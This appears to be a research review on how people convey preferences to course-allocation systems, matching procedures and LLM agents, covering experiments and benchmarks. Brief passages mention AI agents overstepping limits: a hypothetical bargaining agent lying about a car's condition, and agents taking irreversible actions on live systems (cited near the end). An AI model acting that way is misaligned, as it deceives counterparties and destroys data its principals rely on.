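The Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, used to auction places on MBA courses for artificial money. In 2011 it was considering a replacement devised by the economist Eric Budish. Under his system, each student gets a nearly equal budget of points and reports what the courses are worth to them. A computer looks for prices at which demand for each course roughly matches the number of seats. It then buys each student the affordable schedule that scores highest on their report.

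A Wharton student may have hundreds of millions of possible schedules in a term, too many to rank. Instead, students gave each course they wanted a value from 1 to 100, and could add or subtract points for any pair of courses. A student who valued two accounting courses at 60 each but wanted only one could enter −60 for the pair. A complete report for 25 courses has 325 numbers.

Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested the system on 132 Wharton students before the school adopted it. The students used both the auction and the new system to choose from 25 real courses for the coming term, and had ten minutes to fill in the new system's report. The instructions likened filling it in to briefing someone who was going shopping for them. Afterwards, the students saw up to 19 pairs of schedules and said which they preferred in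 each pair, and how strongly. One pair compared the student's schedules from the new system and the auction. Others compared the student's own schedule with another student's, or with the one they would have received with a slightly different budget.

The average student gave values to about half the courses and adjusted the value of one pair, and at least half the students adjusted none. Budish and Kessler treated students' direct choices between schedules as their true preferences and checked whether the reports ranked the schedules in the same order. They did in 84 per cent of 1,661 comparisons, so an agent following the report would have matched the student's choice at that rate. The other 16 per cent were conflicts, and this rate fell to 8 per cent where students strongly preferred one schedule. In a typical conflict, the report put the wrong schedule ahead by 38 points, or about 13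 per cent of that schedule's value. Conflicts with gaps of more than 100 points occurred in 2.4 per cent of comparisons.

Those gaps are calculated using points from the same reports that the comparisons had just contradicted, so they do not measure how much students lost. A student who forgot to enter a value for a favourite course could lose a great deal and show only a small gap.

The direct choices also contain errors. Students whose two schedules differed compared them twice, at the beginning and end of the questions, and 17 of 115 changed their answer. If those changes were random slips, each answer had about an 8 per cent chance of being wrong. At that rate, slips in the direct choices could account for nearly half of all conflicts. Some of the 17 may have liked the two schedules equally, but the form had no option for saying so.

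| | Judged by students' reports | Judged by direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their schedule from the new system | 79 | 56 |
| Preferred their schedule from the auction | 35 | 42 |
| No clear preference | 1 | 17 |
| Got the same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| Envied fewer classmates under the new system | 35 | 40 |
| Envied fewer classmates under the auction | 4 | 23 |
| Envied nobody under either | 93 | 65 |
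| Envied equally many under both | 0 | 4 |

A student envies another if they prefer the other's schedule to their own. Based on their reports, 39 students envied someone under at least one system, but based on their direct choices, 67 did. The new system's lead over the auction also shrank, from 44 students based on reports to 14 based on direct choices. This is partly due to the optimizer's curse, since the new system picks schedules for their high scores.

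The remaining lead of 14 is modest evidence that the new system was better (one-sided p = 0.094). Grouping students by session gives a clearer result. A majority favored the new system in six of the eight sessions, and the other two were tied. Students didn't receive the schedules they chose, so some may have answered carelessly. Budish and Kessler argue that carelessness would have made the new system look worse than it was, since random answers push any comparison towards a tie.

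### What the students could not put into numbers

Students made more mistakes in reporting how strongly they preferred courses than in reporting how they ranked them. Suppose one schedule contains a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favourite courses, and another contains the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. The first schedule is better whatever the exact values are. But if one has the first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth favourites and the other has the third to the seventh, which is better depends on how much more the student likes the top two. Reports were 21 percentage points more likely to conflict with direct choices in comparisons of the second type. Some of those comparisons were between schedules with similar scores, but the difference was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler controlled for the gap in scores.

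The form also had no place for some things students cared about. Wharton's staff thought that at least some students highly valued having a class every day from Monday to Thursday, which they could not express by scoring courses and pairs. When only the lower-scoring schedule had this feature, a conflict was about 15 percentage points more likely. This feature accounts for only 15 of roughly 260 conflicts, but the researchers checked only two attributes that the form left out.

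Pair adjustments caused no detectable harm, but only 87 comparisons involved any. Every student chose from the same 25 courses, so we can't tell from the experiment whether conflicts would have been rarer with ten courses.

Wharton introduced the system in 2013 as Course Match. The school trained students to report how strongly they preferred one course to another, and let them see more of the ranking that their numbers implied. The share of students who got none of the 20 most popular courses fell from 32 to 13 per cent, and the share satisfied with their schedule rose from 45 to 64 per cent. These figures reflect the whole change and don't measure how accurately students reported their preferences. Wharton later turned its software into a company in which Budish holds shares.

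### Correcting a report with a few comparisons

If students compare schedules more reliably than they score courses, a system can use their comparisons to correct the scores. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, designed a version of Course Match that does this. It trains a model of each student's preferences on that student's report, then asks the student to choose between two affordable schedules that the model rates highly. It retrains the model after each answer, and the student can stop at any time. Researchers have since tried language models for similar work.

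In their worked example, a student can take two of four courses but cannot afford courses 1 and 2 together.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Schedule chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Student's report | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| Model after one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| Model after two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

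No reported value is off by more than 10 points, but all four errors are in favour of the wrong schedule. The best schedule is 25 points ahead by the true values and 5 points behind by the reported values. Two answers are enough to correct the choice, even though three of the model's four values are still wrong.

The system keeps a ranked list of the schedules a student has already compared. To place a new schedule, it asks the student to compare it with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. After 25 answers it has ranked at least ten schedules, which gives the student's preference between 45 pairs. If each new schedule were compared only with the current favourite, 25 answers could give the preference for as few as 25 pairs. Soumalias and colleagues note that some general methods would need more than 100,000 questions per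 student, because they don't use answers about one schedule to estimate the student's preference for similar ones.

In simulations by Soumalias and colleagues, asking students ten questions raised their average utility by 7 to 11 per cent and that of the worst-off student by 17 to 29 per cent. The researchers generated the simulated students' preferences, so they could measure the losses exactly, and calibrated the students' reporting mistakes to the data from Budish and Kessler. The gains persisted when they varied the mistakes and when they made the preferences purely additive. But researchers cannot tell from the Wharton data whether a conflict between a student's report and direct choice came from an error in the report or a slip in the choice. A simulation that matches the conflict rate may therefore give its students too many reporting mistakes, and real students would then gain less.

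In the Wharton experiment, about 16 per cent of comparisons showed a conflict, and about three-quarters of the students had at least one. Soumalias and colleagues incorrectly describe the 16 per cent as the share of students who would have preferred another schedule.

### Misreports when honesty is the best strategy

Many countries assign university or hospital places through a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each applicant ranks programmes, and a computer applies to the first one for them. Each programme provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the rest, and the computer then applies to the next programme on each rejected applicant's list. A programme can drop an applicant it has kept if a better one arrives later. When no rejected applicant has a programme left to try, the places become final. An applicant who lists every acceptable programme in their true order can never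 do better with a different list, because applying to an unlikely favourite first does not harm their chances elsewhere.

Researchers cannot see applicants' true preferences, but some submitted rankings contain an obvious mistake. If a programme offers the same place with and without a scholarship, almost everyone should prefer the place with the scholarship. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, looked for this mistake among applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. The applicants had heard repeatedly that honesty was the best strategy, and that the funding had no conditions attached. Many still ranked an unfunded place above the funded one in the same programme, and weaker applicants did so more often.

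Artemov, Che and He (2023), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, compare this with similar studies in Hungary and Australia. They count applicants who put the worse version first and those who listed only the worse version. The last column gives the share of these applicants who would have got a different place if they alone had corrected the mistake. The share is given as a range because nobody knows where the applicants would have ranked the better version.

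| | Applicants who could have made the mistake | Made it | Would have got a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 92,777 | 17% | 4–9% |
| Australia | 2,915 | 35% | 1–20% |
| Israel | 672 | 19% | 2–8% |

The Hungarian row comes from a 2020 draft. The published version, *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023), finds that 11 per cent of college applicants passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3 and 18.7 per cent of them, or about 14 to 21 of every 1,000 applicants, lost money as a result, at an average of $6,600 each. Averaged over everyone who passed up the chance, the loss was roughly $800 to $1,200.

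An earlier draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2017), found that costly mistakes moved waivers from richer students to poorer ones, so other students gained part of what the applicants lost.

The US medical match, which assigns new doctors to hospitals, has no such pairs of places. Rees-Jones (2018), in *Suboptimal behavior in strategy-proof mechanisms*, surveyed medical students instead. Of 579 students, 17 per cent said they had misrepresented their preferences, some of them to try to get a better placement, although this could not help them. The survey does not estimate how much this harmed them, and it misses anyone who misreported without realising or did not want to admit it.

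People can make these errors even when they know exactly what they want, because they misunderstand what the system will do with their report. Few of the errors come from having too many attributes to describe. The two versions of a Hungarian programme differ only in who pays, but applicants still ranked them in the wrong order or left one out. Budish and Kessler cite an experiment in which researchers assigned people preferences over five objects, and 23 per cent failed to report them in the right order.

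### Frequent mistakes that cost little

The expected loss from a mistake is the chance that it changes the result, multiplied by the loss if it does. Suppose two applicants make the same mistake of leaving a waiver worth $6,600 off their lists. The one with a 1 per cent chance of receiving it gives up $66 on average, while the one with a 50 per cent chance gives up $3,300.

Applicants seem to respond to this difference. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024), in *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, find that Hungarian applicants pass up the waiver more often when it becomes harder to get. In Australia, Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic ‘Mistakes’*, studied applicants who could list a course at full fees, about A$17,000 a year, or at a subsidised rate, typically about A$7,000. Of the 1,009 who listed only the full-fee version despite having room for both, between 14 and 201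 would have got a different place by adding the subsidised one. Applicants could revise their lists over several months, and as time passed, more left out a subsidised course but fewer of them lost by it.

Even so, someone who qualified for the subsidy but paid full fees for a three-year degree lost about A$30,000. Applicants with weaker school records left out subsidised courses more often, but they were no more likely to make a mistake that mattered. Those mistakes were more common among applicants with high scores in the national exam, who had more courses within reach.

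Artemov and colleagues built a theory on this pattern. In a large system where applicants know their own scores, the score needed for each programme becomes predictable. Applicants can then safely leave out programmes that are out of reach and programmes they like less than one that is sure to admit them. They show that almost everyone could submit a dishonest list and nearly all would still get their favourite among the programmes that would accept them. The overall result would be almost the same as if everyone had been honest.

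The theory assumes that any loss from a mistake shrinks towards zero as the system grows, so this result does not show that harmful mistakes are rare. The Hungarian applicants who lost $6,600 each do not fit that assumption well. The result also does not extend to systems that break ties by a lottery held after people apply, as New York's school choice programme does. Applicants there can't know that they have no chance of getting into a popular school, so leaving it off their list may always hurt them.

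In a small system, a mistake that doesn't affect the applicant who makes it can still change what other people get. Artemov and colleagues give an example with three applicants and three single-place colleges. One applicant will end up at the third college whatever they do. If this applicant applies only there, the other two both get their first choices. If this applicant honestly lists the two better colleges first, they displace one of the others, who then displaces the other, and both end up with their second choices.

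A procedure can produce fewer untruthful answers than its alternatives and still lead to worse results. In one part of a laboratory experiment in *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020), participants told the truth more often under one procedure than under the others, but each untruthful answer was more likely to affect the result. Groups using that procedure reached the allocation that full honesty would have produced only 12.6 per cent of the time, significantly less often than under the other procedures.

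### Reading preferences from a list

Studies of admissions detect only mistakes that nearly everyone would recognise. If an applicant ranks law above medicine but would have been happier as a doctor, researchers cannot see the mistake in the data. The detected mistakes could therefore be a small share of all reporting errors, and researchers cannot determine that share from the applicants' lists.

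Some of the detected mistakes may not be mistakes. An applicant who hates being turned down by their first choice may prefer to put a safer programme on top, even if they lose something by doing so. *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (2023) describes a proof that if people care how high they ranked the programme they get, any untruthful list can be the best one for someone with suitable beliefs about their chances. Experimenters disagree about how often this happens. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) lists several studies in which loss aversion explains misreporting well, but *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* cites work arguing that it probably does not. An applicant who knowingly gives up a waiver to avoid disappointment still loses the waiver, but an agent that corrected their list would be overruling their choice.

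A list that gets someone the right place can also be a poor guide to what they want. Artemov and colleagues simulated applicants with known preferences and tested how well different methods predicted where they would go after a change in the admission rules. Assuming that everyone would submit the same list as before was wrong for up to 40 per cent of applicants. Inferring preferences from the lists, by assuming that applicants preferred every programme they listed to any they left out, was wrong for 25 per cent. The best method assumed only that applicants preferred the place they got to the others that would have accepted them, and it was wrong for 4.5 per cent.

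An agent that helps with applications could make the same error. If it concluded from last year's list that an applicant had no interest in medicine, it might leave medicine out this year, even if their score was now high enough to get in.

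## Experiments in which people instruct an AI agent

Course-allocation software calculates exactly what a student's report implies. An AI agent has to interpret a report, so it may make sense of a poor one or misread a good one. Researchers have recently begun to test this by having people write instructions for a language model and checking what it does with them.

### Lottery choices and written prompts

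Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online between February and April 2026. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The screen showed each lottery's average payment, variability, smallest and largest payments, and the chance of receiving the largest. Subjects then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them in similar problems. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, and the researchers did not tell them that these choices would serve as the test.

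For each subject, Ellis and Huang set up two agents, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One saw only the subject's first 13 choices, and the other saw only a prompt the subject had written. Each subject's bonus came from a single lottery picked by either the subject or one of the agents, so a useful prompt could increase it. The researchers dropped six people whose prompts were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs, which left 267 subjects.

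| Information used to predict the new choices | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices, read by Claude | 74% |
| The subject's 13 choices, fitted with a standard economic model | 75% |

The economic model assumes that people maximise expected utility with some random error, and it uses one number for how much they dislike risk. Its result was not statistically distinguishable from Claude's.

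An agent that knew nothing about the subject matched 65 per cent of the choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, because many people choose alike. The prompt raised this by six points to 71 per cent, and the choices raised it by nine points to 74 per cent, a gain half as large again. Both gains were small: over 13 questions, the prompt produced about 0.8 more correct predictions and the choices about 1.2 more.

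No agent could match 100 per cent of choices either, because people choose inconsistently. In the life-story experiment, people repeated only 74 per cent of their choices. If lottery choices are equally unstable, even an agent that knew which option each subject usually prefers would match only 74 to 85 per cent of choices. The figure is 85 per cent if subjects waver equally on every question, and 74 per cent if they are certain about roughly half the questions and choose at random on the rest.

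Ellis and Huang changed every question at least slightly for the second round, so their results cannot establish the ceiling. If it was 80 per cent, the prompts captured 40 per cent of what could be learned about the subjects and the choices captured 60 per cent. If it was 75 per cent, the shares were 60 and 90 per cent.

The agent with the prompt matched 95 per cent of the easy questions, against 99 per cent for the agent with the choices. Mistakes on these questions were rarer but may have cost subjects more, because one of the lotteries was clearly better.

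### Why the prompts did worse

Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap arises largely because subjects struggle to put their preferences into words. Their best evidence is the prompts that Claude wrote from the 13 choices alone. Another copy of Claude that read these prompts did about as well as the copy that saw the choices, so the information could fit into text. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while the subjects' averaged 239, or about two sentences.

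When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the prompts GPT wrote did no better than the subjects' own. When GPT read Claude's prompts instead, its match rate rose from 71 to 74 per cent. Since only the text had changed, the improvement points to articulation limits rather than synthesis limits.

However, the experiment had no human readers. If a subject wrote "go for the highest amount unless the chance is tiny", a friend might guess better than Claude did what that person, or at least people in general, would count as tiny. Ellis and Huang also found a smaller gap between the two agents when a subject's prompt resembled Claude's, but this accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the gap.

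Some mismatches between the agent's choices and the subject's may not be failures. The bonus depended on which lotteries the agent picked, and matching the subject's choices earned nothing extra. Someone who knows they panic at any chance of getting nothing might tell the agent to ignore that chance. If the agent obeyed and the subject then panicked, their different choices would count as an error in the match rate. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, many people revised their choices to fit rules they had endorsed, so a prompt may sometimes be a better guide to what a person wants than their next choice.

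Claude's predictions from the prompt differed from its predictions from the choices on 25 per cent of questions. When given both, Claude followed the prompt in 67 per cent of these conflicts, while GPT did so in 49 per cent of its own. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training puts more emphasis on a user's stated goals. That may be right, but the two models differ in many other ways.

In each conflict exactly one of the two predictions is correct, and the match rates imply that the prediction based on choices was correct about 57 per cent of the time. Claude therefore relied too much on the prompt as a forecaster, but it is less clear that it made a mistake as an agent. A traveller who has booked three flights with terrible layovers and now writes "no long layovers" would not want an agent to follow the booking history.

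### Two choices instead of a prompt

Two of the harder choices were enough to raise the match rate to the prompt's level, while two easy ones raised it only to 68 per cent. Additional choices helped less and less.

Choices had the largest advantage for people who broke the rules of expected utility theory. Six of the first 13 questions could reveal the Allais pattern or its reverse, and Ellis and Huang scored each subject from 0 to 4 by how often they showed one. Their estimates imply these match rates:

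| Allais-type patterns shown | Agent with the prompt | Agent with the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 78% |
| 2 | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 61% | 68% |

Ellis and Huang suggest that people with high scores may have higher-dimensional preferences. Someone who follows expected utility theory has to convey only how much they value different sums of money, but someone who also gives extra weight to certain probabilities has to convey that too. They may not notice that they weight probabilities this way when they choose, and may leave it out of their written instructions.

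Some high scorers may have been careless, since random clicking would also produce many Allais-type patterns. However, random clicking would make a person's choices hard to predict from any source, which should have narrowed the gap between the two agents, but it widened. This is some evidence that more complicated preferences are harder to put into words, although the more complicated preferences here had only one extra feature, not dozens.

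### Picking the better agent

Subjects also had to say which of the two agents they would rather have choose for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the agent that matched them better, a rate that Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from guessing (p = 0.133). Most people chose the agent they thought was better. Those who chose the agent with the prompt thought it was better for them, but on average it was worse.

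A test of 13 questions is too short to show which agent is better for a particular person. The agent with the choices did better for 46 per cent of subjects and worse for 28 per cent, and the rest were ties. If all subjects had the same 25 per cent chance of a conflict on each question, and the same 57 per cent chance that the choices were right when one occurred, luck alone would have put the agent with the choices ahead for about 49 per cent of subjects and behind for about 29 per cent. The Allais results suggest that subjects differ, but much of this split could still be luck.

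Subjects therefore had little chance of reliably identifying which agent would do better. Someone who always picked the agent with the choices would have been right about 62 per cent of the time, not far above the 56 per cent that subjects achieved. Their clearer mistake was to greatly overestimate the difference in performance between the agents, whether they chose the prompt or the data.

### Haggling through a prompt

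In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that bargained over a used Toyota Camry. They gave everyone the same goal so that differences in taste could not explain differences in results. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal had $4,000 of gains to divide.

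Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's. They first saw examples of good and bad playbooks, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Their bonus was the average gain from the two roles divided by 1,000, so a person whose agents got half the gains each time earned $2. An agent that failed to reach a deal gained nothing. For comparison, people also negotiated directly with each other, exchanging offers in real time under the same conditions.

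The agents' deals varied widely, even though the agents had the same facts and the same goal. Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas and published notes on it, writes that 73 per cent of the variation depended on who wrote the instructions. Participants' measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17 per cent, and a numerical summary of the prompts' text explained 63 per cent. These shares overlap because the traits affect the results through the text. Changing the AI model made little difference.

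Results did not vary much more when people bargained through agents than when they bargained in person. *Agentic Interactions* says only that the dispersion was, "if anything, greater". *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives more detail, but it comes from eLLMo, which sells simulated shoppers and has an interest in the findings. It reports on samples of 299 people for the AI negotiations and 304 for the human ones. Variance was 16.5 per cent higher with agents, which makes the typical spread about 8 per cent wider. It also reports that about 35 per cent of the human deals split the gains evenly, compared with 14 per cent of the agents' deals. A person may settle for half because asking for more feels rude, but an agent may not hold back unless its instructions mention fairness.

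Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an AI agent to pursue one's objective "machine fluency", and suggest it could become a new source of inequality. It is hard to tell how much their experiment measures this skill rather than skill at haggling. The goal could be stated in one sentence, so hardly anyone can have struggled to say what they wanted. But the playbooks also had to cover tactics, such as how low to open and when to walk away, so someone who could instruct an AI agent well might still have written a bad one because they were poor at haggling.

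The results for men and women suggest that bargaining and instructing an agent are at least partly different skills. According to eLLMo, women selling the car themselves did worse than men, but women's selling agents did better than men's, even though the agents did not know who had written their instructions. If the prompts had simply passed on people's bargaining skill, men's agents should have done better. Alternatively, some women may know how to bargain hard but dislike doing it face to face, which writing a prompt lets them avoid.

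Imas and colleagues also describe a "specification hazard". A prompt is an incomplete contract, and the agent fills the gaps according to an objective it acquired in training, which nobody can inspect. In eLLMo's example, a seller tells the agent to get the best deal possible, but the agent instead tries to avoid conflict or to finish in as few rounds as it can. An employer could address a similar problem with a human negotiator by offering a commission, but a commission does not make a language model work harder.

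In this game, a weak prompt mostly moves money from its author to the other side. The total falls only when the agents fail to agree. The wide spread of results therefore shows how unequally people gained from their agents, but not how much they lost as a group by using them. A household that delegates both its purchases and its sales could lose money each time if its prompts are weak.

### Agents that people help to design

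Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that could represent them on household energy, including tariffs and electric car charging. Each participant completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description. Participants corrected this description in an hour-long interview. One woman wanted the agent to take into account that she would rather have beautiful windows, even if it meant being cold.

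Participants then answered three questions about energy and read their agent's answers to the same questions. If the answers differed a lot, GPT-5 revised the description using the participant's comments, and the agent answered again. Later, participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the new answers showed much less consistent agreement. Some agents took the same side as their principal in every scenario, and others in almost none. The agents never chose "neither", although people sometimes did, and the agents were more likely than people to be strongly for or against a proposal.

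One scenario was about slowing down car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The interviews had not covered car charging. The agents wrote about the benefits to the grid, while the people worried about needing the car in a hurry.

Correcting an agent did not always teach it the underlying preference. One participant opposed social tariffs, which give poorer households cheaper energy, but the agent kept supporting them until the description explicitly stated the objection. When a later scenario included such a tariff, the agent opposed the whole proposal, although the participant was neutral on it. A student who corrects the value of one course in a report does not run this risk, because the software won't apply the correction to other courses.

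Fell calls this kind of process an "overtrust engine". Participants had mostly seen answers they had already helped to fix, and they had put work into the agent and wanted it to succeed. The descriptions were also rather flattering. Some participants moved towards their agent's view. One had objected to automated control of appliances, but after reading his agent's answer he decided that his real objection was to control by outsiders. The agent may have helped him discover what he already thought or given him a new opinion, and the agreement rate would be the same in either case.

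The study gives good reason to suspect overtrust but cannot show that taking part caused it, because Fell had no comparison group of people who were given a finished agent without being involved. Participants never saw how their agents handled the new scenarios, so their high ratings may have been reasonable given what they had seen. Fell also accepts that people's views on unfamiliar topics shift, which makes the later survey an unstable standard. Shifting views could explain scattered disagreements, but they don't easily explain the disagreements on car charging, which all went the same way.

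### When the instructions leave something out

Fell's agents were much more alike than the people they represented, but the agents in *Agentic Interactions* reached at least as wide a range of deals as people did. The difference probably comes from what the instructions covered. The car playbooks in *Agentic Interactions* told each agent how to act in the situation it would face. Fell's energy descriptions left out car charging, so 12 copies of one model filled in the missing information in much the same way.

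Fell found that agents agreed best with people on questions where people also agreed with one another, and that the description hardly mattered on those questions. Agreement among people also helped the uninformed agent in the lottery experiment reach 65 per cent. Anyone who tests a personal agent should therefore also test one that knows nothing about the person. Otherwise they may credit the instructions with matches that the model's defaults would have produced anyway. As with the misjudged refundable tickets, mistakes will not cancel out if many people's agents share those defaults.

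### From lotteries and cars to houses

| | Ellis and Huang | Imas and colleagues | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing lotteries | Bargaining over the price of a car | Answering questions about household energy |
| Where the goal came from | The subject's taste for risk | The experimenters | The participant's own views |
| What counted as success | Predicting later choices | Dollars gained | Agreement with later answers, and the participant's own verdict |

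An agent could succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. A bargaining agent that gains an extra $500 by lying about the car's condition does well on money earned, but its principal might never have told that lie. An agent that copies a person's every choice gets a perfect match rate even if the person regrets half of them.

None of the three experiments varied the number of attributes, so they do not test whether small errors do more harm when preferences have many dimensions. A lottery consists of sums of money and their probabilities, and the car's buyer and seller disagreed only about the price. Ellis and Huang leave higher-dimensional choices to later work. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a more varied competition, in which people around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, the scenarios included the sale of a chair, a rental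 contract and the terms of a job. Comparing how each participant's agents did on the chair and on the job could show whether good instructions get harder to write as the number of issues grows. Bargaining over real possessions, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, would add preferences that the experimenter did not assign.

People who struggle to describe how they choose between lotteries won't necessarily struggle more to describe what they want in a house. House buyers have more to convey, but they also have better words for much of it. Few people ever discuss their attitude to variance, but most can say that they don't want to live on a main road.

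Choices, on the other hand, would probably lose much of their advantage. In the lottery experiment, two choices could replace a prompt partly because one number describes a person's taste for risk fairly well, as the success of the simple economic model suggests. A house buyer who cares about three attributes out of twenty would have to answer at least eleven yes-or-no questions to identify them, but can name all three in a sentence if they think of them. An agent that had seen the buyer turn down two houses could explain the refusals in many ways, and would learn more from hearing that the buyer's father uses a wheelchair.

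## Tests of AI agents given incomplete instructions or long tasks

An agent that isn't told the buyer's father uses a wheelchair still has to pick a house. It can guess what the buyer would want, look for clues, or ask. When people write their own instructions, as they did in the lottery and car experiments, researchers can't be sure which details are missing. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Researchers can remove known details from these tasks and see what the agent does without them.

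### Shopping without stated preferences

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to see what agents buy for someone who has expressed no preferences. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The researchers told the agent to choose what would suit a typical person. They randomly shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each shopped from nearly 4,000 of these pages.

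Each product's position was random, so product quality cannot explain why products sold more in some positions. The table applies the paper's estimates to eight identical products. An agent that ignored position would choose each one 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Model | Most-chosen position | Share of purchases | Least-chosen position | Share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
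| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Choosing by position does a shopper no harm when the products are identical. By the same estimates, though, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude and GPT-4.1, and a 17 per cent rise with Gemini. The doubling is probably an extrapolation, since the researchers kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market. Even so, a shopper using such an agent could pay noticeably more for a stapler because of where the shop put it.

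Stating a preference changed what the agents bought. The newest models almost always followed a stated budget, colour or brand, and an instruction to prioritise price made the agents give more weight to price and less to the "Overall Pick" label. Telling them to ignore a product's position hardly helped, and position still affected their choices when they read a plain ranked list instead of a web page. A longer instruction can therefore correct an agent's wrong guess about how much price matters to the shopper, but it may not correct a habit, such as favouring certain positions, that doesn't come from a guess about the shopper.

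The models' habits also differed. When shopping for fitness watches, Claude bought one Fitbit 45 per cent of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25 per cent of the time. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. All three models are now more than a year old, and given that switch, current models may favour the same positions, different ones or none.

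Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found similar differences in how companies' models bargain. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents knew exactly how each contract would affect their profits, but nobody told them what to offer. When both sides used the same model, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's.

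In the car experiment by Imas and colleagues, changing the model made little difference. Their participants wrote playbooks full of tactics, which may have left less room for the model's habits to affect the outcome. Stronger models did help in one respect in Liang and Xu's test, where the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations and the strongest group never did.

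### Noticing a gap and asking about it

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents notice that an instruction is incomplete. GPT-4o wrote shorter versions of 500 well-described software problems, leaving out details such as error messages. Some agents could question a simulated user who had the full description. When agents had to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 per cent as many problems from the short versions as from the full ones, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54 per cent as many.

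Without encouragement, the models almost never asked. In a separate test, each agent received either the short or the full version and could choose whether to ask. The table shows how often agents asked within their first three turns.

| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Weak | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 82% | 3% |
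| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Weak | 19% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 43% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, but Llama got no better at telling which instructions were incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4 did get better at this. It tended to read the code first and then ask about four questions, mostly about things only the user could know. When required to ask questions, Qwen asked about six, including some it could have answered from the code. It often searched for the files it had to change even after learning which ones they were.

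No one seems to have rerun Ambig-SWE on 2026 models, but newer benchmarks test related skills. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs that paid at least $4,000 each on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. It then builds the software without further contact, and succeeds only if the software passes every test.

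| Model | No contact with the client | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing requirements. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 per cent of tasks after asking questions. It had also helped to write the tasks and tests, which may have favoured it. These results don't show whether 2026 models would notice missing requirements unprompted, because their instructions required them to clarify critical details.

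Li and colleagues also quizzed the agents on what the client wanted. Depending on the model, agents answered incorrectly on 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had left out of the request but later explained in full. These errors are clear cases of synthesis limits, since the agent had been given the information. They seem too rare to explain the whole gap between agents that had to ask questions and agents that were given the full requirements. Much of that gap probably comes from requirements that never came up or that the agent only partly understood.

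An agent that guesses wrong in these tests loses a point, but a wrong guess in real use can destroy data. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions that several companies' agents have taken on live systems.

### Requirements the user discovers along the way

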